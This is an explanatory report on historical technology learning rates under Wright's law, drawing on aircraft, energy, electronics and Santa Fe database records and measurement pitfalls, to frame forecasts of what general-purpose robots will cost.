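# Historical technology learning rates and what they suggest for the cost of general-purpose robots

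## What a learning rate is and how to calculate one

A learning rate is the percentage by which a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. If the 1,000th washing machine cost $500 to make and the 2,000th cost $400, the learning rate over that doubling was 20 percent. Researchers have calculated learning rates for aircraft, chemicals, solar panels, computer chips and dozens of other goods, and forecasters use them to estimate what a product will cost once factories have made many more of it. People now want such an estimate for general-purpose robots, because the price will largely determine how many employers and households buy one.

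Cumulative production, or experience, is the total number of units made up to a given date. If a factory halves its annual output, its cumulative production still grows, but more slowly.

### Wright's finding

The idea came from aircraft manufacturing. In 1936 Theodore P. Wright, director of engineering at the American manufacturer Curtiss-Wright, published a paper on how the number of aircraft built affects their cost. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a study of wartime bomber production, Wright plotted cost against an airplane's place in the production sequence and got a curve that dropped steeply and then flattened. On logarithmic scales, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the curve became a straight line. This means that every doubling of the number built lowers cost by the same percentage, a relationship known as Wright's law. Wright had little data,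 with fewer than 150 aircraft in one of his two cases and fewer than 40 in the other.

Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, explained the pattern to managers using aircraft production. The fourth plane needed about 80 percent as much direct labour as the second, the eighth 80 percent as much as the fourth, and the hundredth 80 percent as much as the fiftieth. At that rate, the tenth plane takes less than half the labour of the first. Hirschmann also reports that an American air base commander noticed the pattern in 1925, eleven years before Wright's paper.

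Wright's reasons for the fall in cost, quoted by Mishina, include workers becoming more proficient, fewer design changes to confuse them, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Only some of these are learning in the ordinary sense. Mishina points out that they match, almost item for item, the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory, which Smith used to explain the benefits of large scale. Thompson (2012) writes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. The name stuck anyway, though it suggests that learning causes the fall in cost, which the arithmetic alone cannot establish.

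### The formula

Write C₁ for the cost of the first unit and y for cumulative production. Wright's law is then

C(y) = C₁ × y^(−α)

where α, the experience exponent, sets how fast cost falls. To find the effect of one doubling, divide the cost at 2y by the cost at y:

C(2y) / C(y) = [C₁ × (2y)^(−α)] / [C₁ × y^(−α)] = 2^(−α)

Both C₁ and y cancel, which is why the percentage is the same at every point on the curve. The quantity 2^(−α) is the progress ratio, the fraction of the old cost that remains after a doubling. Whatever has gone is the learning rate:

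learning rate = 1 − 2^(−α)

Conversely, α = −log₂(1 − learning rate). *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives 0.8 as a typical progress ratio, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32 and a learning rate of 20 percent. Older literature mostly quotes progress ratios, where a higher number means slower learning. An "80 percent curve" is therefore the same as a "20 percent learning rate". *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) writes the formula above as Y = aX^b, with a negative exponent b = −α.

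Calculating a learning rate requires at least two pairs of cost and cumulative production. *Experience Curves for Energy Technology Policy* (International Energy Agency, 2000) has two such pairs for solar modules. Its fitted line gives a price of $32 per watt at cumulative sales of 1 megawatt and $5.90 per watt in 1992, when cumulative sales had reached 340 megawatts, both in 1992 dollars. The price fell by a factor of 5.4 while cumulative sales grew by a factor of 340. Dividing log 5.4 by log 340 gives α = 0.29, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−0.29), or 18 percent. With more than two points, the usual method is to fit a straight line through the logarithms and read α off its slope. The solar figures are prices, which include the seller's margin. Most published learning rates use prices because firms seldom disclose their costs.

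According to Ahern and Ritschel (2025), Wright found that the cumulative average cost, meaning the average over all aircraft built so far, fell by a constant percentage. Many later analysts apply the same formula to the cost of the latest unit. Over long production runs, the two versions have the same learning rate but different cost levels. If the average follows a 20 percent curve, the latest unit costs about 68 percent of the average (the factor is 1 − α). From here on, unit cost means the inflation-adjusted cost of a unit made at the stated point.

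### Ten doublings

A product might cost $50,000 per unit once makers have built 10,000 units. Ten doublings multiply cumulative production by 1,024, to 10.24 million units. At a 20 percent learning rate, the unit cost would then be $50,000 × 0.8^10, or about $5,400. The table repeats this calculation for four learning rates and gives the number of units needed at each rate to bring the cost down to $10,000.

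| Learning rate | Exponent α | Cost after 5 doublings (320,000 units) | Cost after 10 doublings (10.24 million units) | Total units needed to reach $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.074 | $38,700 | $29,900 | 28 trillion |
| 15% | 0.234 | $22,200 | $9,800 | 9.6 million |
| 20% | 0.322 | $16,400 | $5,400 | 1.5 million |
| 30% | 0.515 | $8,400 | $1,400 | 230,000 |

Small differences in the learning rate have little effect at first. After one doubling, a product that starts at $50,000 costs $42,500 at a 15 percent rate and $40,000 at a 20 percent rate, a gap that a change in steel prices or a discount could hide. After ten doublings, the first costs nearly twice as much as the second. At a 5 percent rate, the product will never reach $10,000, because that would require building 28 trillion units.

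### Young products and old ones

Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production rather than to time. A learning rate is the fall in cost per doubling of that production, so the time to the next doubling depends on how much has already been made. In the solar example, going from 1 to 2 megawatts cut the price by 18 percent, but at 100 megawatts the industry had to sell another 100 to get the same cut. The IEA estimates that conventional coal plants might need roughly 1,000 gigawatts of new construction to double their total, so the effect would hardly be noticeable in a stable market. Even with the same learning rate as solar modules, coal plants could show almost no fall in cost from one decade to the next.

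Suppose makers of the $50,000 product build 10,000 a year and never expand. The first doubling of cumulative production takes one year, the second takes two, the third takes four, and the tenth is complete after 1,023 years. If output has instead been growing by 40 percent a year for some time and continues to, cumulative production also grows by about 40 percent a year. It then doubles roughly every two years, and ten doublings take about 21 years. At 10 percent growth, they take 73 years.

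In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) examined cost and production records for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production rose roughly exponentially in almost every case. While that lasts, Wright's law is hard to tell apart from generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much is produced. The two laws predict different costs when production growth speeds up or stalls. Anyone using Wright's law to predict when a price will be reached therefore also needs a production forecast, which may well be less reliable than the cost forecast.

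### One factory or a whole industry

Wright's law began as a claim about a single aircraft model in a single plant. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) note in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that researchers have since applied it at every level up to the total world output of a product. A "learning curve" usually describes a factory and an "experience curve" an industry, though McNerney and colleagues observe that some writers use the terms interchangeably.

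Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War, is a good example of the factory kind. Mishina found that the five aircraft delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. The standard line fitted to the monthly data gives a learning rate of 27.9 percent per doubling for labour hours, but labour was only part of the cost. The price the government paid per plane fell about 40 percent over the programme, from $242,200 to $144,824, while labour hours fell almost 90 percent. Materials made up most of the cost of an airplane, and Boeing's assembly workers had little influence over the price of aluminium. The later planes were also better, so the fall in price somewhat understates the progress.

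The share of work done by hand seems to affect the learning rate at this level. Hirschmann reported learning rates of about 20 percent where three-quarters of the direct labour was assembly and the rest machine work, 15 percent where the split was even, and 10 percent where machine work made up three-quarters. He explained this by saying that people learn and machines do not. He recognised that this was too narrow, since the engineers who improve the machines also learn, and his own figures for oil-refinery units showed that most of the saving came from better designs rather than better construction work.

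An industry-wide experience curve includes all of this, plus the effects of competitors copying one another, cheaper parts from suppliers, research and larger plants. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, popularised the idea in the 1960s. *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*, the firm's own account, describes an early puzzle at a factory that made parts for both black-and-white and colour televisions. The two kinds of part used the same labour and processes, but their costs fell at very different rates. The consultants tentatively suggested that the two products were at different points on a cost curve, which fits the arithmetic of young and old products. They then developed the general concept by studying semiconductors, where they could compare many products with different growth rates.

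The IEA reports that learning rates for firms and for whole industries have similar distributions. Their averages are therefore similar, but a particular firm's rate may not apply to its industry, or the industry's rate to the firm. For example, a new factory may cut its labour hours by a third in its first year, mostly by correcting its own early mistakes, while costs across its industry barely change.

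Either kind of curve also depends on where the count starts. Boeing had built 134 earlier B-17s, mostly prototypes and small batches, before the mass-produced version. A count that begins with the mass-produced version runs from 5 planes to 6,847, a little over ten doublings. A count that includes the earlier planes runs from 139 to 6,981, fewer than six doublings. The same fall in hours over fewer doublings gives a much higher learning rate. Hirschmann describes a related problem. When a factory brought in a new model, labour hours per plane jumped back up and the curve in effect started again.

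### General-purpose robots and the need for a prior

A general-purpose robot is a robot of any shape that is meant to do many physical tasks in unprepared places, with changes to its software allowing it to take on new ones. An industrial arm, by contrast, typically repeats one job, such as welding a car body, in a space that engineers have arranged around it. Giving the arm a new job usually means new tooling and a new layout. The owner of a general-purpose robot would hope to give it a new job in an ordinary kitchen or warehouse by loading new software. A wheeled machine with two arms may therefore qualify, but a humanoid that can only walk and wave does not.

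Companies have built too few general-purpose robots for their cost data alone to give a reliable estimate of the robots' learning rate. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent and each estimate of unit cost could be off by 10 percent in either direction, which is optimistic for a young industry with secretive firms. After one doubling of cumulative production, the measured rate could be anywhere from 2 to 35 percent. After ten doublings, the same errors would leave it between 18 and 22 percent. By the time companies have built enough robots to measure the rate precisely, most of the fall in cost that people wanted to forecast will already have happened.

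A forecaster with little data on a new product can start from the learning rates of other products. The set of past cases used this way is called a reference class, and a prior is the range of values, with their probabilities, that the forecaster holds before seeing data on the new case. If most products in the reference class had learning rates between 10 and 25 percent, the prior for the new product puts most of its probability there. As data on the product come in, the forecaster shifts the range towards them, slowly at first and faster as cumulative production goes through more doublings. *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), a paper on spreading investment across technologies, mentions 1996 work by Mazzola and McCardle in which extra output both lowers a producer's costs and improves its estimate of how fast they are falling.

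Nagy and colleagues make the statistical case for borrowing in this way. They assume that technologies follow the same kind of process with different parameters, which lets them pool the data and put error bars on a forecast for a technology with little data of its own. They included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production data. They also found that forecasting errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the rival laws. Choosing the right comparison technologies for a new product may therefore matter more than choosing the right equation, and it is not obvious whether general-purpose robots should be compared with cars, computers, aircraft or washing machines.

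## The recorded spread of learning rates

Researchers have been collecting published learning rates since at least the 1980s, and forecasters can use these collections as a starting reference class for general-purpose robots. The rates run from below zero to well above 40 percent. The median is 16 to 17 percent in a set of energy records, 19 to 20 percent in a set of factory studies and about 34 percent in a set of 51 mostly industrial products.

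Over ten doublings, the cost of the $50,000 product from the earlier example would fall to about $7,800 at a learning rate of 17 percent and to about $800 at 34 percent.

### Factory studies and energy reviews

In 1984 John Dutton and Annie Thomas published the best-known early collection of learning rates, with over 100 rates from 22 field studies of manufacturing firms. The rates therefore describe single companies rather than whole industries. *Learning Rates for Energy Technologies* (McDonald and Schrattenholzer, 2001) gives their median as 19 to 20 percent, and *Wright meets Markowitz* puts the vast majority between 5 and 40 percent.

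One product in the collection, the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar airliner of the 1970s, had a negative learning rate, meaning that it became more expensive to build as Lockheed built more of them. McDonald and Schrattenholzer treat it as good evidence that companies can lose experience they have gained when production is interrupted.

Energy modellers needed learning rates for power plants and had mostly borrowed them from studies of other products. McDonald and Schrattenholzer, of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, collected 26 sets of cost and production data and estimated a learning rate for each. Most of the data concern power plants, pipelines, wind turbines and solar panels, but some cover the Model T Ford, Japanese air conditioners, pocket calculators and laser diodes. They listed another 16 rates from publications whose raw data they did not have.

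The median of the 26 rates is 16 to 17 percent, and seven of them are 8 percent or lower. The 16 borrowed rates have a median of about 18 percent. McDonald and Schrattenholzer thought this close enough to Dutton and Thomas's figure to recommend rates from outside the energy sector as a starting point for technologies not yet studied in detail. A forecaster who borrows an energy technology's rate for robots applies the same advice in reverse.

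They also showed how much the choice of rate could matter, using a hypothetical power technology that costs $2,000 per kilowatt and has to reach $1,000 to compete. At a learning rate of 20 percent, the industry would have to build 9 gigawatts to reach that cost, and would spend $2 billion more than if the technology had been competitive from the start. At 10 percent, it would have to build 96 gigawatts and spend an extra $16 billion. Both rates are well within the recorded range.

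Even the rates for a single technology can vary widely. Combined-cycle gas plants, which use the exhaust heat of a gas turbine to drive a steam turbine, have both the lowest of the 26 rates (−11 percent, for plants worldwide from 1981 to 1991) and the second highest (34 percent, for plants in the mostly rich countries of the OECD from 1984 to 1994). The negative rate is based on prices, which a few large manufacturers may have kept high for a time. Rates for wind power range from 4 percent for larger Danish turbines to 32 percent for American wind electricity.

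Weiss, Junginger and colleagues (2010), in *A review of experience curve analyses for energy demand technologies*, did the same for products that use energy rather than supply it. These products are useful for thinking about robots because they are largely manufactured goods for homes and businesses. Their average learning rate was 18 percent, plus or minus 9 percentage points, with individual rates spread evenly on either side.

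Weiss and colleagues also found that learning rates varied about as much within clusters of similar technologies as between them, by around 7 points in each case. Correctly identifying the cluster that general-purpose robots belong to would therefore only partly reduce a forecaster's uncertainty, because rates within that cluster would still typically differ by about 7 points.

In 2015 Edward Rubin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed the published rates for 11 ways of generating electricity. The rates averaged about 23 percent for solar power, 12 percent for onshore wind and 8 percent for coal plants. For most technologies the rates differed widely between studies, in some cases by a factor of ten. Rubin and colleagues could not readily explain the differences by the period, region or measure of experience that each study used.

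Learning rates for power plants partly reflect plant size. Builders made plants larger over time, which lowers the cost per kilowatt even without learning. McDonald and Schrattenholzer cite an estimate for American coal plants of only 1 to 6.4 percent after removing the effect of size. *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology* (2025) adds that a simple learning rate may underestimate cost reductions while a technology is still growing in size and overestimate them once it nears its maximum size. The averages for power plants therefore depend partly on how far plants had grown when the costs were recorded.

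### The dispute over nuclear costs

Nuclear power is the best-known technology with a negative learning rate. In the United States, reactors completed in the 1980s typically cost several times as much per kilowatt, after inflation, as those ordered in the 1960s. Researchers broadly accept this but disagree about whether the same happened in other countries.

France matters most to this argument because conditions there should have favoured learning. One state-owned utility, Électricité de France, ordered 58 reactors over about two decades, built to a few standard designs. In 2010 the energy researcher Arnulf Grubler concluded that the cost per kilowatt had nevertheless roughly tripled between the first reactors and the last, which he called negative learning by doing. He had to estimate the cost of each reactor from the utility's yearly spending because the utility had not published those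 costs.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, France's public audit office, published construction costs for the reactors. Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque analysed them in a 2015 paper and found that Grubler had overestimated the cost increase. Costs had still risen, mainly when the utility moved to larger and newer designs, but later reactors of the same type tended to be cheaper. On this account, French engineers learned from building reactors, but each change of design cancelled some of the gain.

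Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus widened the comparison in 2016 with cost data for 349 reactors in seven countries. They argued that the sharp rise in American costs was unusual and that costs in South Korea had fallen. They used overnight costs, which exclude interest paid during construction. Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler objected that leaving out interest hides a real expense, especially for plants that took a decade or more to finish.

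The new French data make a tripling of costs unlikely, but no one in the dispute has shown that French reactors became cheaper overall. The learning rate was probably somewhat below zero for France and well below zero for the United States. These rates are hard to reconcile with the 5.8 percent that McDonald and Schrattenholzer calculated for all OECD countries between 1975 and 1993, since France and the United States had the group's two largest fleets. The record also shows that a national programme can build one product for decades without its unit cost falling. In this case, the cause was probably that reactors are huge, vary from one site to another and kept changing in design.

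For solar power, *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares forecasts that use one learning exponent for all countries with forecasts that use a separate exponent for each, and rejects the separate exponents on both empirical and theoretical grounds. This finding may not apply to nuclear reactors, because solar modules are traded around the world while much of the work on a reactor takes place at the site. Robots will probably be more like solar modules in this respect, so worldwide production is likely to be a better measure of experience than national production.

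### The Santa Fe database

The Santa Fe Institute hosts the Performance Curve Database, which was the largest collection of its kind when Nagy and colleagues published their analysis in 2013. They took the data from research articles, government reports, market research and other published sources, and included everything they could find that met a few basic conditions. This gave them 62 records, each 10 to 39 years long, in four groups: chemicals, hardware, energy and everything else.

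Doyne Farmer and François Lafond later used a version covering 66 technologies from 1929 to 2013, which is public in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) calculated an experience exponent for 51 of these technologies.

Converting all 51 exponents to learning rates gives a median of about 34 percent. The middle half of the rates run from 23 percent (solar modules) to 44 percent (transistors). A third of the products have rates above 40 percent, which few of the firms Dutton and Thomas studied exceeded.

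Some of the highest rates cannot be right. Seven of the 51 products have a learning rate above 50 percent, including cars at 86 percent and milk at 83 percent. Any rate above 50 percent corresponds to an exponent greater than 1 in Wright's law, which would let a factory make an unlimited number of units for a finite total cost, even though every unit needs materials. For cars and milk, Lafond and colleagues used a measure of performance instead of cost, and for cars they measured experience by distance driven. They also estimated how much of each product had been made before its record began, using a method that tends to give slow-growing products very high rates.

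Neither of these collections includes lithium-ion cells. In 2021 Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimated that the cells' price per unit of energy capacity fell by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative market size between 1992 and 2016. The table lists their figure with rates from the other sources, ordered from slowest to fastest. Lafond and colleagues give the length of each record but not its dates.

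| Technology | Learning rate | Period | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactors, France | Below zero, size disputed | 1970s to 1990s | Construction cost per kilowatt | Grubler; Escobar Rangel and Lévêque |
| Combined-cycle gas plants, worldwide | −11% | 1981–1991 | Price per kilowatt | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| Hydropower plants, OECD | 1% | 1975–1993 | Investment cost per kilowatt | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
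| Wind turbines | 5% | 19 years | Unit cost or price | Lafond and colleagues |
| Nuclear plants, OECD | 6% | 1975–1993 | Investment cost per kilowatt | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| Air conditioners, Japan | 10% | 1972–1997 | Price per unit | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| Primary aluminium | 13% | 39 years | Unit cost or price | Lafond and colleagues |
| Model T Ford | 14% | 1909–1918 | Price per car | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
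| Lithium-ion cells | 20% | 1992–2016 | Price per unit of energy capacity | Ziegler and Trancik |
| Solar modules | 23% | 41 years | Price per watt | Lafond and colleagues |
| Laser diodes, Sony | 23% | 1982–1994 | Production cost per unit | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| Pocket calculators, US | 30% | Early 1970s | Price per unit | McDonald and Schrattenholzer |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 38% | 37 years | Unit cost or price | Lafond and colleagues |
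| Transistors | 44% | 38 years | Unit cost or price | Lafond and colleagues |
| Hard disk drives | 47% | 19 years | Unit cost or price | Lafond and colleagues |

Learning rates are low for most large structures that crews assemble on site and high for electronics. Cars and air conditioners, the complete machines that most resemble a robot, have rates of 14 and 10 percent. The air-conditioner rate may be too low, because prices were erratic while a new type was replacing the old one. McDonald and Schrattenholzer got 17 percent using only the years after prices settled.

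The exact order is less reliable than the general pattern. Lafond and colleagues' two records for low-density polyethylene, a common plastic, give learning rates of 35 and 24 percent. Their rate for laser diodes is 17 percent, compared with 23 percent in the table. Rates for solar modules are more consistent, at 18 to 23 percent in several worldwide records.

The fast electronics rates at the bottom of the table may be a poor guide to the price of a whole robot. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor on a modern chip is very different from the separate component of the 1950s. Customers buy chips rather than single transistors, and manufacturers have used most of the fall in cost to put more transistors on each chip. A robot maker could likewise use cheaper parts to build a more capable robot and leave its price unchanged.

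More recent figures suggest that the cost of some technologies is now falling more slowly from year to year. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA, 2026), the costs of solar power and onshore wind have begun to stabilise after more than a decade of steep declines. It expects further but smaller reductions up to 2035. Battery storage is still getting cheaper quickly, and the installed cost of a large four-hour system fell by close to 30 percent in 2025.

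These annual figures do not show that the learning rate for solar power has changed. Solar power is now an old product in the sense described earlier, so its annual cost reductions can shrink even at a constant learning rate. IRENA's figures also cover whole projects, including land, labour and grid connections, which may get cheaper more slowly than modules. Similarly, comparing a 30 percent fall in battery costs over one year with a 20 percent learning rate requires knowing how much cumulative production grew that year.

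### Which products are missing

None of these collections is a random sample of products. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their database consists of experience curves from the literature and that this limits how far their results apply to other products. They knew of no database with suitable cost data for all products. People tend to publish a cost curve when it shows an interesting fall in cost, so the literature probably contains too many products with high learning rates.

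Lafond and colleagues also removed some products themselves. They started with the 53 of the original 66 technologies that Farmer and Lafond had found to be improving at a statistically significant rate, then dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose output had not grown. Nuclear power is among the original 66 but not the final 51, so it must have been one of the 13 that failed the test for significant improvement.

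Choosing products that had improved was reasonable for testing a forecasting method, but it raises the median learning rate. If all 13 excluded technologies had learning rates in the lower half of the list, adding them back would reduce the median from 34 to about 27 percent. This is a rough calculation because it is uncertain where each of the 13 would fall. DNA sequencing would offset this reduction slightly, because its cost has fallen extremely fast.

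Chemicals also strongly influence the result. About 36 of the 51 products are chemicals, plastics or synthetic fibres. Many of their records come from a 1972 collection by the Boston Consulting Group, so they end before the 1973 oil crisis raised the price of the raw materials for most plastics. The median learning rate is about 35 percent for the chemicals and 23 percent for the other 15 products, which include metals, electronics, beer and wind turbines. Robots have much more in common with the second group, although 15 such different products are a weak basis for a median.

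Nagy and colleagues argue that combining many independent records should make any biases random instead of systematic, so that they largely cancel out. This works for ordinary measurement errors, but less well when most of the records were selected in the same way, as published success stories are, or when dozens of them describe one industry in one period. Those biases are in the same direction, and adding more records of the same kind does not reduce them.

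The data include almost no products that failed early. The Santa Fe data's ten-year minimum excludes an appliance that was withdrawn after three years of poor sales, even if it failed because its cost had hardly fallen. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely decreased much for any technology in their database, as one would expect from a collection of successful products.

This bias matters more for a forecast of what robots will cost in 2040 than for a forecast of what they will cost after makers have built 10 million. Reaching 10 million would mean that robots had succeeded, so other successful products are a fair comparison. A forecast for 2040 must also allow for the possibility that costs fall too slowly for many people to buy robots, in which case makers may never build 10 million.

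The 51 products also leave out ores, coal and oil, though they include some refined metals. *Wright meets Markowitz* notes that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an experience exponent close to zero, meaning their cost has not fallen significantly over the long run. This matters for any product in which materials make up a large share of the cost, as they did for the B-17.

The dataset's entry conditions may also have excluded some technologies with high learning rates. Nagy and colleagues required the unit to stay the same throughout the record, which rules out products whose function changed as they improved. A mobile phone from 2015 is hardly the same product as one from 1995, so comparing their prices would miss most of the progress. General-purpose robots could have the same problem if new software greatly increases the number of jobs each one can do.

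Together, these biases probably make the Santa Fe median too high as a starting point for robots. They do not fully explain why it is so far above the energy reviews' medians, since even the non-chemical products have a median of 23 percent. Part of the remaining difference comes from how Lafond and colleagues counted experience, which gives a higher learning rate than adding up the recorded production.

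## How much of the spread comes from measurement

Researchers can get very different learning rates for the same product, depending on how they count its past production, whether they use prices or costs, which years they include and what they treat as one unit. These choices probably explain much of the gap between the 34 percent median in the Santa Fe data and the 16 to 17 percent median in the energy records. Random noise in short records spreads the rates further.

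### The two growth rates behind a learning rate

A learning rate combines two simpler measurements. Suppose unit cost falls at a steady yearly rate μ while cumulative production grows at a steady yearly rate r. After t years,

cost = C₀ × e^(−μt) and y = y₀ × e^(rt)

Solving the second equation for t and substituting into the first gives

cost = C₀ × (y / y₀)^(−μ/r)

If a technology's price falls exponentially at rate μ while its cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r, the price follows Wright's law with an experience exponent of α = μ / r. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and researchers call it Sahal's identity. For solar modules, Lafond and colleagues measured a μ of 12.1 percent a year and an r of 31.8 percent a year, which give an exponent of 0.38 and a learning rate of 23 percent. Both annual rates are continuously compounded, so an r of 31.8 percent means that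 cumulative production grows 37 percent each year.

Measuring cost differently changes μ, and counting production differently changes r. The choice of count matters most for products whose production grows slowly, because dividing by an r close to zero magnifies small errors.

### Production before the records begin

Most records start long after a product's first unit was made. Lafond and colleagues estimated the missing production by assuming that output had always grown at the rate g seen in the record. If output in the first recorded year was Q, earlier production was then Q/(1+g) + Q/(1+g)² + …, which adds up to Q/g. This estimate is ten times the first recorded year's output for a product with 10 percent growth, and a hundred times for one with 1 percent growth.

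Milk output grew by only 0.8 percent a year, so the correction assumes about 125 years' worth of earlier production. Cumulative production therefore less than doubled over the 78 years of the record, while the measure Lafond and colleagues used in place of cost fell by more than three-quarters. Fitting Wright's law attributes the whole fall to this increase in production, which gives an exponent of 2.59 and an implausible learning rate of 83 percent.

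The table compares the corrected rates for four products with rates that treat the first recorded year as the first year of production. The last column is a rough calculation from Lafond and colleagues' published growth rates and assumes smooth growth.

| Product | Length of record | Yearly growth in output | Assumed earlier production, in years of first-year output | Learning rate with the correction | Learning rate from recorded output only |
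|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 78 years | 0.8% | 125 | 83% | 20% |
| Titanium dioxide | 9 years | 3% | 32 | 56% | 8% |
| Primary aluminium | 39 years | 9% | 11 | 13% | 10% |
| Solar modules | 41 years | 32% | 3 | 23% | 21% |

Repeating the calculation for all 51 products lowers the median learning rate from 34 to about 17 percent. The middle half of the rates falls from 23–44 percent to about 13–20 percent. Only hard disk drives, transistors and DRAM stay above 28 percent.

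The lower median is close to the energy reviews' figure, but it is probably too low because it ignores production before the record began. Dairies, for example, had been selling milk for centuries by then, so the early doublings look far too quick. The corrected median is probably too high, because output of many products grows fastest in their early years. Suppose output grew by 30 percent a year until the record began and by 3 percent a year afterwards. Earlier production would equal a little over three times the output in the record's first year, but the correction, based on the 3 percent rate, would put it at 33 times. The true median for these products therefore probably lies between 17 and 34 percent.

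Lafond and colleagues used a different method in their study of American production in the Second World War, because wartime output had not grown steadily. They estimated that American factories had built about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, a ratio of 0.2, and applied that ratio to each model. For example, the 680 P-61 Black Widow fighters built during the war count as having 136 predecessors.

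General-purpose robots are new enough that a forecaster can count nearly all of them from the start. The most comparable past records are therefore those that began close to a product's first sales. One example is the solar-module record, where the two methods differ by only 2 points.

### Prices, costs and labour hours

A learning rate measured from prices matches the rate for costs only if the seller's profit margin stays the same. If a product's cost falls by 20 percent per doubling, it drops from $100 to about $33 over five doublings. If the maker sells the first units at cost and later earns a margin of 30 percent of the price, the price falls only to $47, and the measured learning rate is 14 percent. If the margin instead shrinks from 30 to 5 percent as competitors arrive, the measured rate is 25 percent. The same change in margin distorts the rate less over a longer record. Over ten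 doublings, a margin that rises from zero to 30 percent would give a measured rate of 17 percent.

Lafond and colleagues warn of this bias because firms often set prices based on expected learning, for example by selling below cost to drive out competitors. Trade barriers also make prices differ from costs. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Chinese solar modules sell for about a sixth of the price of modules in protected markets such as Japan.

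Wartime prices were unusually close to costs. The American government renegotiated large contracts after the work was done and typically left producers a profit of 5 to 13 percent. If a producer's margin moved from one end of that range to the other over five doublings of cumulative output, a 20 percent learning rate would change by only about 1 percentage point.

Many factory studies measure labour hours instead of cost, which can make a much larger difference. In the wartime data, labour hours per unit fell by 6.6 percent a month on average and unit costs by 0.8 percent a month. Lafond and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Most of the labour records come from aircraft, which improved unusually fast, and new machinery may have reduced labour hours more than total cost. The B-17's labour hours fell far more than its price, which supports the second explanation. Learning rates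 for assembly labour, including many older factory estimates, are therefore likely to be too high to use for the cost of a finished robot.

### The years included

Even for solar modules, the estimated learning rate depends on the years included. The IEA's estimate, from data ending in 1992, is 18 percent. Lafond and colleagues cite an average of 20.2 percent from earlier studies and estimate 23 percent from their own 41-year record. They attribute the differences mostly to data sources, places, periods and ways of counting experience, and partly to their own statistical method.

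The IEA record and the 41-year record both start at around one megawatt of cumulative production, so comparing them gives a rough learning rate for the years after 1992. Over the longer record, the price fell 126-fold in about 18 doublings. It fell 5.4-fold over the first eight or so, which leaves a 23-fold fall over the remaining ten, or a learning rate of about 27 percent. A forecaster in 1992 who trusted the 18 percent rate would have expected the price to fall about 7-fold over those ten doublings.

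The underlying rate may have changed less than these figures suggest. Solar prices fluctuate from year to year, and a ten-year record contains only ten yearly changes. If the true rate had been 23 percent throughout, about a third of ten-year records would still give an estimate below 16 or above 30 percent. Temporary events can also distort short records. Nagy and colleagues note that solar costs rose towards the end of their 1977–2009 record, partly because materials became more expensive, so any short record that ends with those years makes learning look slow.

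### The unit counted

Solar module and wind turbine costs are usually stated per watt or kilowatt, which adjusts for device size. If a 2-megawatt turbine costs $2 million and its 4-megawatt successor costs $2.8 million, the cost per kilowatt has fallen by 30 percent, but the cost per turbine has risen by 40 percent. The learning rate is therefore positive when measured per kilowatt and negative when measured per turbine.

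The measured learning rate also depends on which costs are counted. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* separates the cost of a wind turbine from the cost of the other equipment, installation and permits. Turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper per kilowatt each year since 1980, while the other costs have not fallen, so the total has fallen by only about 3 percent a year. If cumulative capacity grew by 20 percent a year, Sahal's identity would give a learning rate of 13 percent for the turbine and 10 percent for the finished project. The gap will widen as turbines become a smaller share of the total cost.

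In electronics, the choice of unit can greatly change a high learning rate. The 44 percent rate for transistors falls when the unit is a whole chip. Because the number of transistors per chip grows, a chip's cost falls more slowly than a transistor's, and the number of chips grows more slowly than the number of transistors. Subtracting the growth in transistors per chip from both the cost decline and the production growth in Sahal's identity gives a learning rate of about 36 percent per chip if transistors per chip double every two years, or about 19 percent if they double every 18 months.

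Forecasters face the same choice of unit with robots. If a robot's price stays the same each year but it does more work per hour, its learning rate is zero when measured by cost per machine and positive when measured by cost per hour of useful work. Learning rates for cost per watt or per transistor are a better guide to a robot's cost per hour of useful work than to its purchase price.

### Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law

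Sahal showed that the generalised Moore's law and Wright's law make the same forecast when cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, because the yearly fall in cost, μ, then equals α × r. Nagy and colleagues checked this on their 62 technologies by measuring α directly and comparing it with μ/r, and the two values were close in most cases.

Cumulative production grows smoothly even when annual output does not, because each year's output is a small addition to a large total. In the 39-year record for primary aluminium, the yearly growth of output typically varied by about 26 percentage points around its average, but the growth of cumulative production varied by only 4. Lafond and colleagues' formula for this smoothing implies that it removes more than three-quarters of the variation in growth when output grows by an average of 10 percent a year. This makes it hard for researchers to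 tell whether cost responds to production or just falls with time.

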